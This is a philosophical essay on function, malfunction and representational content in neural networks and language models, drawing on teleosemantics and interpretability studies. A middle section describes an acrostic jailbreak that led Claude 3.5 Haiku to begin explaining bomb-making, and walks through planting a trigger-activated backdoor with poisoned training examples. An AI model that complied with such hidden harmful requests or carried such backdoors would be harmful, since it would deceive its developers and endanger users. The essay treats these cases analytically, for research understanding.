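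In a footnote, Cummins accepts that people may say a device's function is to prevent accidents, even though it can't prevent them, if they mean that its designer intended it to. He sets this usage aside because scientists mostly analyse things with no designer, such as brains, or things whose real and intended functions may differ, such as complex computers.

Some defenders of causal roles don't see this as a loss, because they can still say what h1 used to do, what it does now and that somebody dislikes the result. Garson thinks this leaves out something medicine needs, since one purpose of medical research is to document how body parts fail to do what they are supposed to do. On the minimal notion of function, a kneecap crushed so that the knee no longer extends has only changed what it can do. Garson also mentions the debate over whether ADHD is a dysfunction or a different way of working.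 For a selected-effect theorist, the answer depends on how the condition evolved, not on whether society finds it inconvenient.

Neander, Millikan and Garson hold that a part's history determines what its function is, and its present condition determines whether it can perform that function. On this view, h1 still has the function of carrying x1 to the output, and it malfunctions because it can't do so.

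Philosophers call functions "normative" for this reason, but Garson means only that a part with a function can fail to perform it. The word does not imply that anyone is to blame when a heart fails, or that a function is good for anyone or matches anyone's values. Saying that h1 is supposed to carry x1 means that training shaped h1 because it carried x1. It does not imply that h1 still can, or that anyone should want it to.

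### Davies's argument that history does not help

Defenders of the selected-effect account often say its great advantage is that it allows for malfunction. Davies (2000), in *Malfunctions*, calls this "a persistent boast" and argues that the account can't allow for malfunction either.

Davies's argument depends on what counts as a part of the same type. Suppose that dark wings hide a species of moth from birds, and that dark-winged moths have largely replaced pale ones. A broad type would include the moths' wings of every colour, while a narrow type would include only the dark wings that selection favoured. Davies thinks that the selected-effect theorist must mean the narrow type, because only dark wings helped earlier moths and spread as a result. But a pale wing does not belong to that type. By the same reasoning, if selection favoured hearts that could pump, a heart that can't pump does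 not belong to the type that selection favoured, and nothing in that type's history implies that this heart should pump.

The broad type would include the broken heart, but it would also include the variants that selection eliminated. Pale wings would then have the function of hiding moths, just as dark ones do. Davies concludes that historical functions cannot malfunction, and that the historical approach explains malfunction no better than its rivals do.

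Ema Sullivan-Bissett replies that the argument shows at most that a part must start out with the favoured property. A heart that pumped for sixty years and then failed met that condition, and Davies gives no separate argument that it must keep the property to remain a heart. The difficulty therefore concerns only parts that were defective from the beginning.

To cover those, Sullivan-Bissett proposes a type that is wider than the narrow one and narrower than the broad one. A part belongs to it if:

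1. its structure falls within a certain range; and
2. it descends from a part whose structure was also within that range, and which did the job and was selected for doing it.

For hearts, the range might be whatever results from roughly the same genetic process that produced earlier working hearts. In Holt-Oram syndrome, mutations in a single gene often leave a hole in the wall between the left and right sides of the heart. Most of the process has gone as usual, so the result is a defective heart. If the process goes so badly wrong that it produces a shapeless lump of tissue, the lump is not a heart and has no function to fail at. Swampman's heart has the right structure but no ancestors, so it can't malfunction either.

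Sullivan-Bissett accepts that the range has no sharp boundary. This seems reasonable, because doctors would also have trouble saying exactly when a malformed organ stops being an organ.

A related objection, recounted in Capraru's *Note on the Individuation of Biological Traits* (2018), is that selected-effect theory is circular. Bence Nanay argues that its proponents explain functions in terms of functional categories, such as "heart", and explain those categories in terms of functions. Neander and Alex Rosenberg answer that selection acts on lineages, so a biologist can trace a heart's ancestry without first saying what hearts are for. Nanay doubts that we can pick out the lineages.

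Much of this dispute is easier to settle for a trained network. Gradient descent repeatedly changes the same weights, so the fault later occurs in the same unit that training shaped. We therefore don't need to decide whether h1 resembles some earlier unit closely enough.

Something like Davies's problem returns if the fault is large enough. Training gave h1 only the values of u1 and v1. If the fault changes v1 alone, u1 keeps its trained value, and we can describe the unit as a damaged version of what training produced. If the fault changes both weights to 0, nothing that training did to h1 remains. Calling h1 a malfunctioning carrier of x1 would then be like calling the space left by a removed heart a malfunctioning heart.

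A copied neuron can be defective from the start, like an organ with a birth defect. Suppose someone copies a large network to another computer and one of a neuron's thousand incoming weights is corrupted, so the neuron never works in the copy. On Sullivan-Bissett's proposal, the copied neuron is defective because it descends from a working one and shares nearly all its structure. If the transfer turned every weight into noise, none of the copy's neurons would count as malfunctioning, because they would share too little structure with the originals.

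### Whether software can malfunction

A trained network is software, and some philosophers deny that software can malfunction in the way a heart or a car can. *On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2014) distinguishes two kinds of malfunction. An item *dysfunctions* if it is less reliable or less effective than we can justifiably expect of its type, like a cracked windscreen wiper that leaves streaks. It *misfunctions* if it does its job but has an avoidable harmful side effect, like some film cameras that took good pictures but overheated and could burn the user.

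Whether a side effect is avoidable depends on the alternatives. An oven that scorches the floor misfunctions, because other ovens work without scorching it. Floridi and colleagues would not say that a polluting petrol car misfunctions as long as no comparable car runs cleanly, though they expect that judgement to change as clean cars become common.

They argue that a single copy of a program can't dysfunction. Every copy carries out the same instructions, so no copy can do worse than the others unless the hardware fails. If a programmer means to multiply two numbers but writes a plus sign, every copy adds them correctly, and the mistake lies in the design. The same holds for a 2008 update to the game EVE Online, which used the name of a file that the operating system needed to start. Thousands of computers would not start, but no copy of the update was worse than any other.

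A whole type of software can misfunction only in comparison with another type. If one word processor restarts whenever a user switches languages and indents the text, and a comparable one doesn't, the first misfunctions. They attribute even this to errors in the design or the specification. They conclude that Millikan was wrong to think that anything with a function could be defective.

De Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, reply that this argument falsely assumes that a program is a self-contained unit and that its engineers completely control what the machine does by writing it. Software is now too complex for any technique to find every fault reliably, and many people and other programs help create and run it. Its performance can therefore vary, often for the worse, even when the hardware is sound and nobody has made a design error.

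The assumption of complete control fits trained networks especially badly. When a programmer types a plus sign instead of a multiplication sign, we can point to the line that contains the mistake. But nobody chose the value of v1. If that value is bad, the cause might be the examples, the objective or a training run that stopped too soon, and the term "design error" does not distinguish among these.

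The argument also compares each copy with other copies, whereas the selected-effect account compares a component with its own past. Suppose developers round a network's weights to save memory, the rounding cuts one neuron off from the rest of the network, and the developers release a million copies. No copy does worse than the others, so none dysfunctions in Floridi and colleagues' sense. On the selected-effect account, however, the neuron malfunctions in every copy because it can't do what training shaped it to do.

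To show that something has malfunctioned, we need to show that it could not do its job under the conditions it was meant for. A bad result alone is not enough. For example, an anti-aircraft missile designed for slow aircraft may be unable to hit a modern jet even though nothing is wrong with the missile.

### A false answer about a familiar name

A well-studied mistake in a language model shows how hard it can be to decide whether a component has malfunctioned. Lindsey and colleagues looked for the features that determine whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question or says it doesn't know. When someone asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replies that it can't find a sports figure of that name. Features that respond to almost any user's question activate a group of "can't answer" features, so the model declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names activate the group further.

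When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for Jordan activate "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model outputs "Basketball". Lindsey and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the features' activations.

| Question | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Activate "known answer" features | The model names an apparently random sport, in one case chess |
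| Jordan's sport | Suppress "known answer" features | The model sometimes gives a word that suggests uncertainty |
| Jordan's sport | Activate "unknown name" features | This is not enough to make the model decline |
| A paper by Josh Batson, a lesser-known researcher | Activate "known answer" features | The model invents an answer instead of declining |

Most of the results fit the explanation, but the third does not. The researchers also had to change the features by much more than their normal activations to get interesting effects, and they think they have found only part of the mechanism.

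The model gave the false answer when Lindsey and colleagues asked it for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It answered with "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in Karpathy's field that he did not write. Several of the "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. They suggest that the features respond to a familiar name even when the model can't answer the question about it.

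On the causal-role account, the "known answer" features fairly clearly did not malfunction. Relative to the model's capacity to answer questions about familiar people, their function is to suppress the default refusal, and they did this for Karpathy as they do for Jordan. If we instead want to explain the model's capacity to decline when it lacks the answer, the features contribute only so far as familiarity and knowledge go together. Cummins would therefore give them a function with that limit built in, and they did not fail to perform that function either.

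The selected-effect account requires us to know which effect training favoured. Developers fine-tune models like this one to stop them from making things up. If the model could usually answer the fine-tuning questions about familiar people and not the ones about unfamiliar people, two descriptions would fit the history about equally well:

- Training favoured the features because they suppressed refusals for familiar names.
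- Training favoured the features because they suppressed refusals for questions the model could answer.

On the first description, the features performed their function, but it was not quite the right function. Neander's version of the account may favour this reading. As Floridi and colleagues note, she describes what a part was selected for at the "lowest level of description" that applies. Here that would be responding to familiar names, which is how the features achieve anything else.

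On the second description, the features failed to perform their function for Karpathy. But they are like the missile that misses, because they were in the same condition as when they handled Jordan and Batkin correctly. Questions the model can't answer about familiar people are hard cases for features that rely on familiarity. We would have better reason to call this a malfunction if the features had once distinguished such cases and had since lost that ability, perhaps because later fine-tuning disturbed them. Lindsey and colleagues studied only the finished model, so we can't tell from their experiments whether this happened.

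The model as a whole may still misfunction in Floridi and colleagues' sense. It answers questions, but it also invents papers, which is a harmful side effect. That side effect is avoidable if a comparable model can answer as many questions about familiar people without inventing things.

### Silenced units and strange inputs

The memory fault that changed v1 to 0 is the clearest malfunction so far, because h1 can no longer do what training shaped it to do, whatever the conditions. Ablating h1 has the same effect on the output, but the unit and its weights stay intact, and h1 will carry x1 again as soon as the researcher stops holding it at zero. Similarly, a healthy heart does not become diseased when surgeons stop it during an operation. On the selected-effect account, something outside the ablated unit is preventing it from working, so the unit is not malfunctioning. On Cummins's account,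 it has not lost its function either, at least if we describe the system as it is without the researcher's intervention.

An input unlike the training data raises a different problem. The small network was trained on cases with only x1 on and cases with only x2 on. If both are on, the output is about 1. The connection from h1 passes on x1 and the connection from h2 blocks x2, as they did in training. The training history doesn't determine whether 1 is the right output, because this case never had a target. The output will satisfy a user who wants the network to detect x1. A user who wants it to detect x1 *without* x2 will be dissatisfied and may have good reason to complain about the network, but not to say that a component is broken.

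An adversarial input is deliberately strange, designed to make the model fail. Lindsey and colleagues studied one that hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of a harmless phrase and asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to put the letters together and explain how to make one. When asked directly, the model refuses because features for bombs combine with features for making things to activate features for harmful requests. With the hidden word, separate features each contributed letters to the output, and the model did not combine the letters into a word internally before writing them. It then began to comply and stopped only at the start of the next sentence.

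The researchers suspected that the model had not connected the word it had just written with the request for instructions. When they strongly activated a bomb-making feature at that point, the model could refuse immediately. The harmful-request features therefore worked, but they had not received the input that normally activates them.

Some evidence about the history of these features comes from dictionaries trained only on ordinary text, which contained very few features for refusal. This suggests that fine-tuning connected many separate concepts of harm to a general refusal. If it did so because refusing harmful requests improved the score, then producing such refusals is the features' function, and they did not perform it at first. But they are no more defective than another bird's feeding response when a cuckoo chick exploits it.

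We could look for the malfunction earlier in the chain, in the attention heads that might have combined "bomb" with the request. But they too may have been working as training shaped them, on a kind of sentence that was rare in training. A chain of components can fail to produce a refusal even when none of them is faulty.

### Components that work as someone wished

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, deliberately planted in a model, that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Suppose the small network has a third input, t, which is normally off, and a hidden unit h3 that copies it. The output weight v3 starts at 0, and v1 is 1. An attacker secretly adds training examples in which x1 and t are both on and the target is 0.

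On the first such example, the output is 1 too high, so with a learning rate of 0.5, both v1 and v3 fall by 0.5. The ordinary examples, with only x1 on, then push v1 back up. Training settles when v1 is near 1 and v3 is near −1, because these values fit both sets of examples. After that, the network detects x1 correctly unless t is also on.

The developers would say that this network malfunctions whenever someone uses the trigger. On the selected-effect account, however, the connection from h3 is performing its function. It cancels the output when t is on, and v3 has its value because doing so lowered the error on the attacker's examples. If v3 drifted back to 0, the connection would be malfunctioning, even though the developers would welcome the change. This sounds odd only if we expect a function to be something good, which the thin sense of "normative" does not require.

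A component can work against the developers' wishes even without an attacker. Before fine-tuning, a language model learns to predict text, and a sentence that begins "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" very probably continues with the name of a sport. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was run as a text predictor, it continued the sentence with "Pickleball". Any feature that promotes a plausible sport here does what lowered the error in training, but the developers do not want the finished assistant to invent facts about people. Fine-tuning did not necessarily remove such features. In the assistant's reply about Batkin, features for sports still promoted naming a sport, but the "can't answer" features outweighed them.

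The table compares the cases, and its last column gives the verdict of developers who want true and harmless answers or, in the small network, an output that shows whether x1 is on.

| Case | Causal-role account | Selected-effect account | Developers' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answer about Karpathy | "Known answer" features work as usual | Probably no malfunction, though the function is disputed | Failure |
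| Memory fault sets v1 to 0 | h1 has lost its function | h1 malfunctions | Failure |
| Researcher silences h1 | h1 keeps its function | h1 can't perform its function but is not defective | No complaint, since this is an experiment |
| x1 and x2 both on | Connections work as usual | No malfunction, and training set no target | Success |
| Hidden request for a bomb | Harmful-request features work when activated | Function not performed at first, but no component clearly defective | Failure |
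| Planted backdoor | Connection from h3 contributes to the hidden behaviour | Connection performs its function | Failure |
| Plausible guess about Batkin | Sports features contribute to predicting text | Features perform their function | Failure |

The developers see failure in five of the seven cases, but only one is a clear malfunction on the selected-effect account. The counts differ because the account's standard for a component is the effects that training favoured, whereas the developers judge the whole network by what they want it to do. In *Miscomputation*, Fresco and Primiero (2013) make a similar point about ordinary computing, counting malfunction as only one of several ways a computation can go wrong.

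How developers should fix a component depends on the standard they judge it by. If the component is damaged, restoring its old weights will repair it. But if it is doing what training favoured, restoring them will bring back the unwanted behaviour, so developers have to change the training examples or the objective instead.

Floridi and colleagues trace many disputes about malfunction to a gap between the designer's intended function and the user's purpose. For example, a novelist who needs a sport for an invented character called Michael Batkin would want the model to answer "Pickleball" rather than apologize.

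A component does not malfunction just because it fails to serve a user's purpose. Floridi and colleagues give the example of a telephone used to hold a door open. If the door swings shut, the telephone is not a defective doorstop, because it was never a doorstop. Likewise, if a company screens documents with the neurons that Shone and Dunlap identified and a threatening letter gets through, the screening system has failed, but the neurons may be working properly.

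## From function to what a component represents

Researchers often say what a component represents, such as a cat, the city of Paris or a position in a board game, as well as what it does. Philosophers call what a representation is about its content. Because a representation has content, it can be wrong, which is different from failing to perform a function, as a heart does when it fails to pump blood.

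A representation can be wrong only if there is a standard for what it should represent. Smoke usually indicates fire, but smoke from a smoke machine is not an error, because smoke isn't *supposed* to indicate fire. A function could supply that standard. The forum post *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* explains that philosophers hoped a "naturalistic" account of content would let them determine what a physical thing is about from the natural facts. If content depends on selected-effect functions, those facts include the thing's history.

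### Mistaking a horse for a dog

Suppose that some activation usually occurs when a dog is present. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses what makes it represent a dog if a horse in poor light can cause it too. We want to count the activation as mistaken when a horse causes it. But it matches "dog or horse in poor light" even better than it matches "dog", and if it represents the broader category, there was no mistake. Recording the activation more often will not settle which one it represents, since the recordings fit both descriptions.

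Teleosemantics is the theory that content depends on function, usually selected-effect function. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, give the example of neurons in the visual system that respond to edges. Evolution favoured these neurons because they carried information about edges. In the Kanizsa triangle illusion, they can fire where there is no edge, and so misrepresent the scene.

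In the small network, a training history might settle the case of the horse. In the version where training sets the weights on both sides of h1, suppose x1 comes on for 100 training pictures, 90 of dogs and 10 of horses in poor light. The target is 1 for a dog and 0 for a horse. Training on a dog picture raises the output and training on a horse picture lowers it, so if the steps are small, the output for these pictures settles near 0.9. Training strengthened the weights around h1 because of the dog pictures, despite the opposite effect of the horse pictures. On the teleosemantic account, h1 therefore represents dogs, and it is wrong whenever a horse turns it on.

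Coelho Mollo and Millière call such failures malfunctions, but h1 fails because the case is too hard for it, like the missile that can't hit a modern jet, and not because it is damaged. A representation can be wrong most of the time without being defective. An animal may do better with a predator detector that gives many false alarms than with one that misses a single predator, so a state need not represent whatever it usually occurs with.

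Teleosemantic theories also require the system to use the information, which rules out h2 in the original small network.

### Two routes from text to the world

A language model that learns only from text never meets a dog. Critics therefore doubt that its states can represent anything except text. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that they can if two conditions hold:

1. the state carries information about something in the world; and
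2. a selection process favoured the state for carrying that information, which the system uses.

They count training as a selection process of the relevant kind, which some philosophers would dispute.

The information reaches the model indirectly, through people who write about what they have encountered. Coelho Mollo and Millière see nothing unusual in this, since most people have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because others have told them about it. Still, the link between text and what it describes is less reliable than the link between smoke and fire, because people also write about things that are absent, imaginary or false.

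The second condition is harder to meet, because a model's immediate job is to predict the next token. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this its proximate function. They argue that a model can also have ultimate functions, which it performs by predicting tokens, and that some of these concern the world.

Their main argument is based on fine-tuning. Suppose judges read pairs of answers and choose the more truthful one in each. Direct preference optimization then changes the model's weights to make the chosen answers more probable and the rejected ones less probable. An internal state that carries information about the facts helps the model produce the chosen answers, so training favours the state because it carries that information. The model may still sometimes invent facts, but the state can have content despite these errors, because content requires a standard of accuracy and not perfect accuracy.

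The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected in 2024 that fine-tuning is a fairly marginal procedure and does not explain why language models are so impressive, so it would be odd if it determined whether they have content. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that whether a system has content is a separate question from why it is impressive, since many simple animals have states with content but do nothing impressive.

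They argue more tentatively that pre-training, the first stage, in which a model only predicts text, can sometimes be enough. People can describe the same fact in a huge number of ways, so tracking the fact is a more efficient way to predict the text than memorising every wording. Training should therefore favour states that track it.

Their evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a model trained only to predict moves in records of Othello games. In 2023 Kenneth Li and others found that its activations encoded the state of the board. Neel Nanda and others then found directions that marked each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they changed a disc from "yours" to "mine" inside the model, its predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the work to seven language models. They report up to 99 percent accuracy on a measure they call unsupervised grounding,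 and found that the models had learned very similar features of the board.

Coelho Mollo and Millière limit this claim to domains where predicting text gives the right kind of training signal, because most writing lacks Othello's fixed set of pieces and strict rules.

The two routes can give identical models different contents. Suppose one model goes through both training stages, and another goes through only pre-training but happens to end up with the same weights. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the second model has only the content that pre-training can provide.

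### Patterns of words and people's beliefs

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, applies teleosemantics to the same models but concludes that features in a pre-trained model represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs. We can test both claims by asking what each stage of training rewards.

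Pre-training rewards a model for matching what people write, including their mistakes. The error for each prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the training text contains many sentences beginning "The capital of Australia is", and 70 percent continue with "Canberra" and 30 percent with "Sydney". A model that gives these words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average error of about 0.61. A model that gives the correct answer, "Canberra", a probability of 0.99 and "Sydney" 0.01 has a higher average error, about 1.39.

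This supports the paper's view of what the model's *output* is for, but an internal state may have a different function. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, points out that a model could start from the real capitals and then adjust its answer to sound like someone who is bad at geography. Training might then have favoured the earlier state because it tracked the real capitals, which helped the model predict many kinds of text.

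Othello-GPT gives some support to each side. Players can sometimes reach the same position by making the same moves in a different order, and the legal next moves are then the same. A state that tracks the board will work for an order that never occurred in training, while a simple tally of which moves follow which may not. The paper can still call this a statistic about text, but "statistic" then has to cover something as abstract as the position of every disc.

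On the other hand, the list of moves completely determines the state of the board. A model could learn the same thing from computer-generated games, with no physical board. The experiments therefore show that predicting text can favour states that track a structure behind the text. They are weaker evidence that the structure has to be part of the physical world.

The claim about fine-tuning depends on what kind of mistakes the labellers make. Suppose they mistake all ten horses in the 100 pictures for dogs. The target is then 1 for every picture, and the output settles near 1. Training has favoured h1 for coming on when the labellers *believe* they see a dog, and by this standard h1 is not wrong about the horses. But if the labellers make ten mistakes at random, on pictures that look like all the others, the network can't predict which pictures they will get wrong, so the best it can do is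 track dogs.

When raters are usually right, a model's training history fits both "what is true" and "what the raters believe". The standard example of the frog suggests one way to choose between them. Frogs snap at small, dark, moving things, but Williams, following Shea, says that their task is to catch flies or food, because catching food kept the behaviour going. Snapping at a dark pellet did not feed the frog. But a model gets the same reward for a false answer that convinces a rater as for a true one. By this reasoning, when raters judge from memory, training favours states that track the raters' beliefs.

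The facts affect the reward more when raters look up the answers, and more still when the reward depends on something other than opinion, such as whether a program the model wrote runs correctly. Williams draws a more generous conclusion about fine-tuning with human feedback. He thinks it selects against false or unsuitable answers because they are false or unsuitable, and so gives the model tasks that involve getting the facts right.

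*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that a system can have some abilities that matter in the world, including understanding, without states that are directed at the world. On this view, LLMs need not be incompetent even if the paper is right about content.

### Whose standard it is

*How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?* (Cojocariu 2023) is a reply to Coelho Mollo and Millière that appeared in 2026 in a journal issue dated 2023. Cojocariu accepts that training involves real selection but asks "selection against what?" A frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry, so the animal that represents flies also suffers when it gets them wrong. A language model's standard of accuracy comes from its raters, who know about the world, while the model receives a number that makes similar text more or less likely. Cojocariu concludes that the model's selection history derives its connection to the world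 from the raters.

This describes the training signal accurately, but a standard set by someone else does not seem to rule out content. A dog trained to find explosives works for treats and has no interest in explosives, and its handler decides what counts as success. The dog's response to a smell can still be right or wrong about what is in a suitcase. The usual definitions of selected-effect function also do not require the system that has the part to set the standard.

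Cojocariu also objects that a language model lacks the kind of contact with the world that a dog has when it smells explosives. A frog's detector stops firing when the fly goes away, but a model's states follow text about the world. Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars. They soon use words like "outside" differently, because going outside can kill them. The model continues to recommend stepping outside for fresh air until someone trains it on text the settlers have written.

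The model's advice is bad, but it can still be about something. A settler who had learned about the outdoors only from old letters might make the same mistake, and we would call it a false belief. Cojocariu would answer that the settler can attach words to a lifetime of direct experience, much as a child has met cats before learning the word "cat". On this view, teleosemantics describes creatures that already have contact with the world and does not explain how they acquired it. The objection is therefore mainly to teleosemantics. If content requires experience, a selection history will not be enough to give a model content, however well that history fits the two conditions.

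*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) takes a position between the two. It traces a chain from human activity to language, then to training data, weights and activations, and treats any reference a model has as derivative of what people do. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept the chain but think the model's states at the end of it can have their own content, as most people's thoughts about uranium do.

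Some newer systems have more direct contact with the world. In a 2026 blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss robots whose training combines images, language and movement. At least some of their internal states persist because they help the robot act successfully. Attaching a camera or robot arm to a finished language model would not have this effect, because it would not change what training had favoured.

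### Accounts that rely less on selection

Jacqueline Harding proposed in 2023 that a component represents a property if it carries information about the property, the rest of the system uses that information, and the component can misrepresent the property. According to Williams, Harding tests for use by changing the component's activation and checking whether the model gets worse at a task. The researcher stipulates the task, so the test does not depend on the model's history.

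To apply this account, a researcher could first use a probe to look for the information, then ablate the component to see whether performance suffers. To test for misrepresentation, they could give the component the wrong value and see whether the output fits that value. Othello-GPT does well on all three tests, while the unit h2 passes only the first. Researchers could read the board from Othello-GPT's activations, its predictions depended on those activations, and when they changed one disc in the represented board, it predicted moves for that board instead of the one in the real game.

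Researchers can choose the task freely, which makes the account easy to use, but their choice also determines what counts as an error. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" is wrong if the task is to name the capital, but right if the task is to predict what people will write. Causal-role functions depend on the researcher's choice in the same way.

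Williams also examines accounts based on structural correspondence. An internal structure corresponds to an external one if we can pair up their members so that relations among the first match relations among the second. For example, a rat's brain has place cells, each most active in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. This pattern preserves which places are close to one another, and the rat may use it to plan a route. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and others found a modest match of this kind in language models, whose activations for colour words such as "violet" and "turquoise" partly mirrored the similarities between the colours.

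Such matches are easy to find, so a correspondence is not enough to make something a representation. Williams adds two requirements:

- Causal sensitivity: later processing must respond to the internal relations. Neurons may differ slightly in colour, and their shades might match some pattern in the world, but the brain does not respond to the shades.
- Success relevance: the system must do better at its task because the internal structure matches the external one. Distances between activations in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids, but this would not help the frog.

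Jack Merullo and others found some evidence of causal sensitivity in language models. They took a vector that a model had added to its activations when it moved from "Poland" to "Warsaw", and added it when the model was dealing with China, which pushed the model towards "Beijing". The procedure had no effect in 37 percent of cases, but the successes suggest that later layers respond to the relation between a country and its capital.

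Success relevance is harder to show because patterns of words resemble the world. People write about violet and purple in similar ways, so a model that matched only the use of colour words would also roughly match the colours. Williams proposes an experiment to separate these two kinds of match. "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", the capital. A researcher could adjust a layer's activations to fit either the real capitals or the word patterns more closely, and see which change improves the model's performance more.

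The researcher must also decide what counts as improvement, and Williams returns to training history to settle this. For a model that has only been pre-trained, success means assigning higher probability to the words people actually write. For a model fine-tuned on human judgements of its answers, it can mean giving true answers. This account therefore uses history to set the task and present structure to determine what the model represents while doing it.

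A 2023 experiment by Chen, Gan and others came close to this test. They moved two models' activations for a city towards or away from the values that a probe associated with the city's real latitude and longitude. Moving them away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, while moving them closer helped only a little. But Williams notes that both models had only been pre-trained, so the researchers should have scored them on predicting text, not geography. They also did not try the rival adjustment towards word patterns.

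Even a complete version of the experiment could compare only the structures that a researcher had thought of. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that models' contents are partly or wholly "alien", because their training is so unlike human learning. The activations for Sydney might then fit some third pattern, for which people have no word, better than they fit either its map coordinates or the words that tend to appear near its name in text.
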